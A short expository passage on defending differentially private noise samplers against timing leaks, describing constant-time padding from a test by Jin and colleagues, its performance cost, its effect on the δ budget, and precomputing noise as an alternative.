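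A program can prevent the leak by always taking the same time to draw noise. In Jin and colleagues' test, padding every draw to 41 microseconds made the sampler about 10% slower. That limit was long enough for 99.5% of noise values, and a designer has to count the chance of exceeding it towards δ. Generating the noise in advance, when nobody can time it, avoids the delay.
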